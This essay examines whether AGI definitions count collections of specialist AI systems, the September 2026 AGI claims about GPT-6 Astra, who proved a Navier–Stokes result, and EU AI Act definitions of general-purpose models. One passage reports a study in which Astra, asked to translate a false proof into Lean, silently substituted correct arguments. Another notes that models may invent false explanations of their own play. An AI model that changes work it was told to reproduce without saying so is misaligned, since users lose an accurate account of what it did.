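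Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues, rates AI systems separately on breadth and performance. It puts AlphaZero at the top level for narrow systems and the 2023 version of ChatGPT at the lowest level for general ones. The ratings depend on what a system can do, not on how it works inside, so a collection of specialised systems could qualify as general. But a general system must also be able to learn new skills, which a fixed set of specialised systems can't do.

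*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares an AI with a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the hierarchy that psychologists use for human intelligence and gives each a tenth of the total score. A system with no long-term memory could still score 90 per cent, so the paper also looks at the score for each ability. It warns that tools can hide a missing ability, for example when a model that can't store new memories relies on searching documents. This warning is a reason to doubt some collections, but it doesn't rule out systems with several parts.

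| Definition | What must have the ability | Unconnected specialists | Specialists with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One unified software system | Fail | Probably fail, if each was built for one of the tests |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines | Fail, because assigning work is also a task | Pass, if they cover every task |
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems | Doubtful, if people have to assign the work | Pass, if they cover most work |
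| *Levels of AGI* | Any system, judged by what it does | Fail, because they can't learn new skills | Pass, if they can learn new skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | An AI compared with an educated adult | Fail, if no part has the missing abilities | Might pass, unless tools only disguise a gap |

### The Metaculus clause as a test

The Metaculus clause clearly excludes a menu that starts one of four unrelated programs. The exam program might find the right answer but be unable to explain how, and the Atari program might explore every room but be unable to name a ladder or a key.

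It is harder to classify a language model that uses a specialised Atari program to play the game and reports on its progress. The model could watch the same screen, name the objects and say how many rooms were left, so it would pass the check. But it would seem to break the rule, because the Atari program is a sub-system specialised to one of the tasks. If people disagree about such a case, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote.

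The check is weak partly because the explanations don't have to be true. Metaculus says it isn't really testing introspection. The language model could therefore invent a reason for the Atari program's jump, just as it might for a Go program's move. A single network can also invent reasons, so a false explanation doesn't prove that a system is a collection either.

A single network isn't necessarily general. Metaculus wants a system "applicable to many problems", but tests it on only four tasks. A company could train one network on those four tasks and nothing else. The network would contain no separate sub-systems and could comment on its own play, but it might be useless at a fifth task.

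The 100-hour limit may exclude ready-made specialists more effectively than the unity clause does. An Atari program that had already practised for thousands of hours would exceed the limit, however the language model described the game. If the language model wrote its own Atari program within the 100 hours, the system would still consist of a model and a game program, but it would have a much better claim to pass because the model would have produced the skill itself. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in an ARC-AGI-3 game, where it wrote programs to find routes and predict patrols.

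A stricter check of unity, which most people would pass easily, would be to give the system information through one ability and see whether it affects another. For example, an examiner could tell the system in words that the next room's floor disappears every few seconds. If the language model only generates commentary on the game, the Atari program will play exactly as before. If the warning changes how the system plays, the two parts share at least some information.

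Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* is a later version of the question with a more modest title. In November 2025 it had 1,523 forecasters and a median forecast of 21 October 2027. The combined forecast gave a 25% chance of a date before 25 December 2025 and a 25% chance of a date after 30 March 2032.

The forecast's range of more than six years may reflect disagreement about the wording as well as about technology. For example, it is hard to confirm that a model trained on much of the web has seen fewer than ten SAT papers. Since that forecast, GPT-6 Astra has learned to play unfamiliar games without instructions, so the Atari condition now looks easier to meet. It is no easier to judge whether a system meets the conditions on unity and training data.

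### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Spyglass reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported his announcement on 8 September. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that it was his second such announcement that year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents. Huang is hardly a neutral judge, because OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of the kind of chip that Nvidia sells.

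In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI wanted to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack". He was explaining why the company didn't want separate products for consumers and businesses, so "one system" here means one product, which is a different kind of unity from the one Metaculus means. When the interviewer asked whether a real AGI would have to keep learning after its training, Brockman replied that it didn't matter whether a system stored memories in its weights or in written notes, as long as the whole system could learn and adapt to its user.

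He also described Astra's ability to operate a computer as "almost this universal connector". Earlier models could use a program only if somebody had written software to connect the two, but Astra can use the screen, keyboard and mouse. This makes a rule against joined sub-systems harder to apply, because almost any specialised program can now become one of the model's tools. We don't call an accountant who uses a spreadsheet a collection of specialists, though we also don't credit the accountant with the spreadsheet's arithmetic.

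Others think AGI arrived years before September 2026. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were already general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks today's models still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power.

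Researchers from the field that first used the term "AGI" responded on 10 September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and it checks Astra against a long list of proposed tests. Astra's results were strong but uneven. It scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench.

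The AGI Society then objected that abilities shown by several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had just announced a solution to a famous problem in mathematics, which seemed to support the claims about AGI. But a stronger internal model had found the proof, and OpenAI had used Astra only to formalise and verify it.

This objection is clearly right. If one person writes a symphony and another copies out the parts, we haven't learned that the copyist can compose. But its force depends on the claim. Brockman's statement that OpenAI had reached AGI could be about everything the company had built, including its unreleased models, in which case the proof is relevant evidence. It is much weaker evidence that Astra is an AGI.

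The AGI Society's own comparison has a similar difficulty. For the Turing test, its table gives Astra's result as "Prior GPT evidence", but earlier GPT models are also different networks from Astra. Applying their results to Astra requires inferring that it kept the ability. That is a reasonable inference about a newer and stronger model, but models sometimes lose abilities when developers retrain them.

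### Who proved the Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it doesn't, because within a finite time the flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the problem as solved the same day.

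The work involved many agents and at least two models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that about 10,000 agents worked in parallel, at a cost of millions of dollars. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents reached a solution about 88 hours after the first one started, and Astra then took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

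The division between the model that discovered the proof and the one that translated it is less clear than it looked. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean translation uses different arguments from the written proof in places. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

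Bastounis and colleagues first demonstrate the problem with a simple example. They gave Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

which is negative at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra produced a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). It had corrected the mathematics while supposedly translating it.

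They found comparable changes in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the written paper limits the size of a function and its derivatives (rates of change) up to order m by using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4, while the closest Lean version needs order m + 5. The paper relies on a sum whose terms shrink with the third power of a quantity, whereas the Lean proof uses a fourth power. The two versions also limit the effect of pressure with different formulas, which they reach by substantially different arguments.

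The mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI told the newspaper that its models may have found two different proofs.

If they did, the AGI Society may have underestimated Astra's part. A model that replaces some of the arguments in a proof is doing mathematics as well as translating. But we can't conclude that Astra could have solved the problem, because it began with a complete solution from a stronger model. A direct test would give Astra the problem without the written proof and with a similar amount of computing power.

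The internal model's later work is easier to attribute. In October OpenAI released 372 groups of mathematical results after giving the model about 4,000 problems. According to the Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

A related proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, is at the opposite extreme. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge published it shortly before OpenAI's announcement, after almost a year of work in which they made extensive use of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The proof shows what two mathematicians and several models could do together, so listing it as an ability of any one of those models would be a mistake.

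### What European law regulates

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, so it has to define what counts as one model. *General-purpose AI models*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can become part of many different products. The definition excludes models that companies use only for research and development before release.

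The definition applies however a company sells its model, so the main network that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share is still one model. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the EU AI Act, also separates models from AI systems. A model becomes a system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface.

The Act doesn't set a minimum number of tasks for a model to count as general. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offer a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's summary, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

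The law firm Freshfields explains that the rule is only a guide. A model can exceed the threshold and still be too narrow, and one below it may count if it is general enough. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the example of a large model that turns speech into text. It generates language and uses enough computing power, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well.

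The same reasoning applies to a very large model trained only to play games. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists gaming, weather forecasting and sharpening images as specialities that the guidelines exclude if the model lacks broader abilities. Under the Commission's guidelines, a giant successor to AlphaZero would therefore not be a general-purpose model, however well it played, which is also the conclusion of the argument from Go.

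Systems built from several models are harder to classify. Under Recital 100 of the EU AI Act, a system that includes a general-purpose model is a general-purpose AI system if that model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. ChatGPT Voice, for example, would qualify.

A collection made up entirely of specialists is harder to classify as a general-purpose system, because the Act defines such a system as one based on a general-purpose model. Suppose a company trains 1,000 specialists, using 10²¹ operations for each. Together they take 10²⁴ operations, ten times the Commission's threshold, and they might cover more tasks than many language models. But training each one takes only a hundredth of the threshold, and each does one narrow job, so none would normally count as a general-purpose model. Without such a model, the collection wouldn't count as a general-purpose system.

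The company would still have obligations, because the Act also regulates systems according to their use. A specialised system that screened job applicants, for example, could fall under the rules for high-risk AI. But the company would avoid the duties for general-purpose models, which apply before anyone chooses a particular use.

This gap matters little while the best way to build a broad system is to start with a generalist. A useful selector or coordinator would probably be a language model, and might itself be general-purpose. The gap would matter more if general ability came from a group of agents with different skills. A regulator could also argue that closely connected networks are one model, as the experts inside a mixture-of-experts model are. The Act doesn't separately define "AI model", so this point could be disputed.

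### When the number of systems matters

Anyone who says that an AI has an ability has to specify what "an AI" refers to. A customer deciding whether to pay for Astra needs to know what Astra can do with the tools and memory that come with it, and can't learn that from a proof by an unreleased model. The system with the ability can be more than a single network. For example, people can attribute an ability to Astra with a particular harness, provided that they name the harness and the customer can use it.

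Laws that regulate models also need to define where a system ends, so that the authorities know which company to question and what it should test before release. A trained network is a convenient unit because it has an identifiable developer and can go into thousands of products. If the law counted every possible combination of networks, a developer could be responsible for connections that it neither made nor knew about. But the number of networks is a poor measure of danger, so regulators have good reason to test likely combinations as well.

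Forecasts of how AI will affect work don't need to distinguish between one system and several. A company that automates its accounts department will save the same wages whether it uses one network or twelve, if the quality and cost are the same. That is why the definition of high-level machine intelligence is more useful here than the Metaculus clause, and why Hanson compared AGI with the output of an economy. Forecasters do need to know how much work people still do to connect the systems. If three employees have to pass information between twelve specialised systems, their wages are part of the cost.

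The choice between specialised and general systems can still affect when AI reaches each occupation. Specialised systems tend to reach one occupation at a time, because someone has to build and test each system. A general system can improve at accounting, translation and customer service on the same day, which would give workers less opportunity to move from one of these jobs to another.
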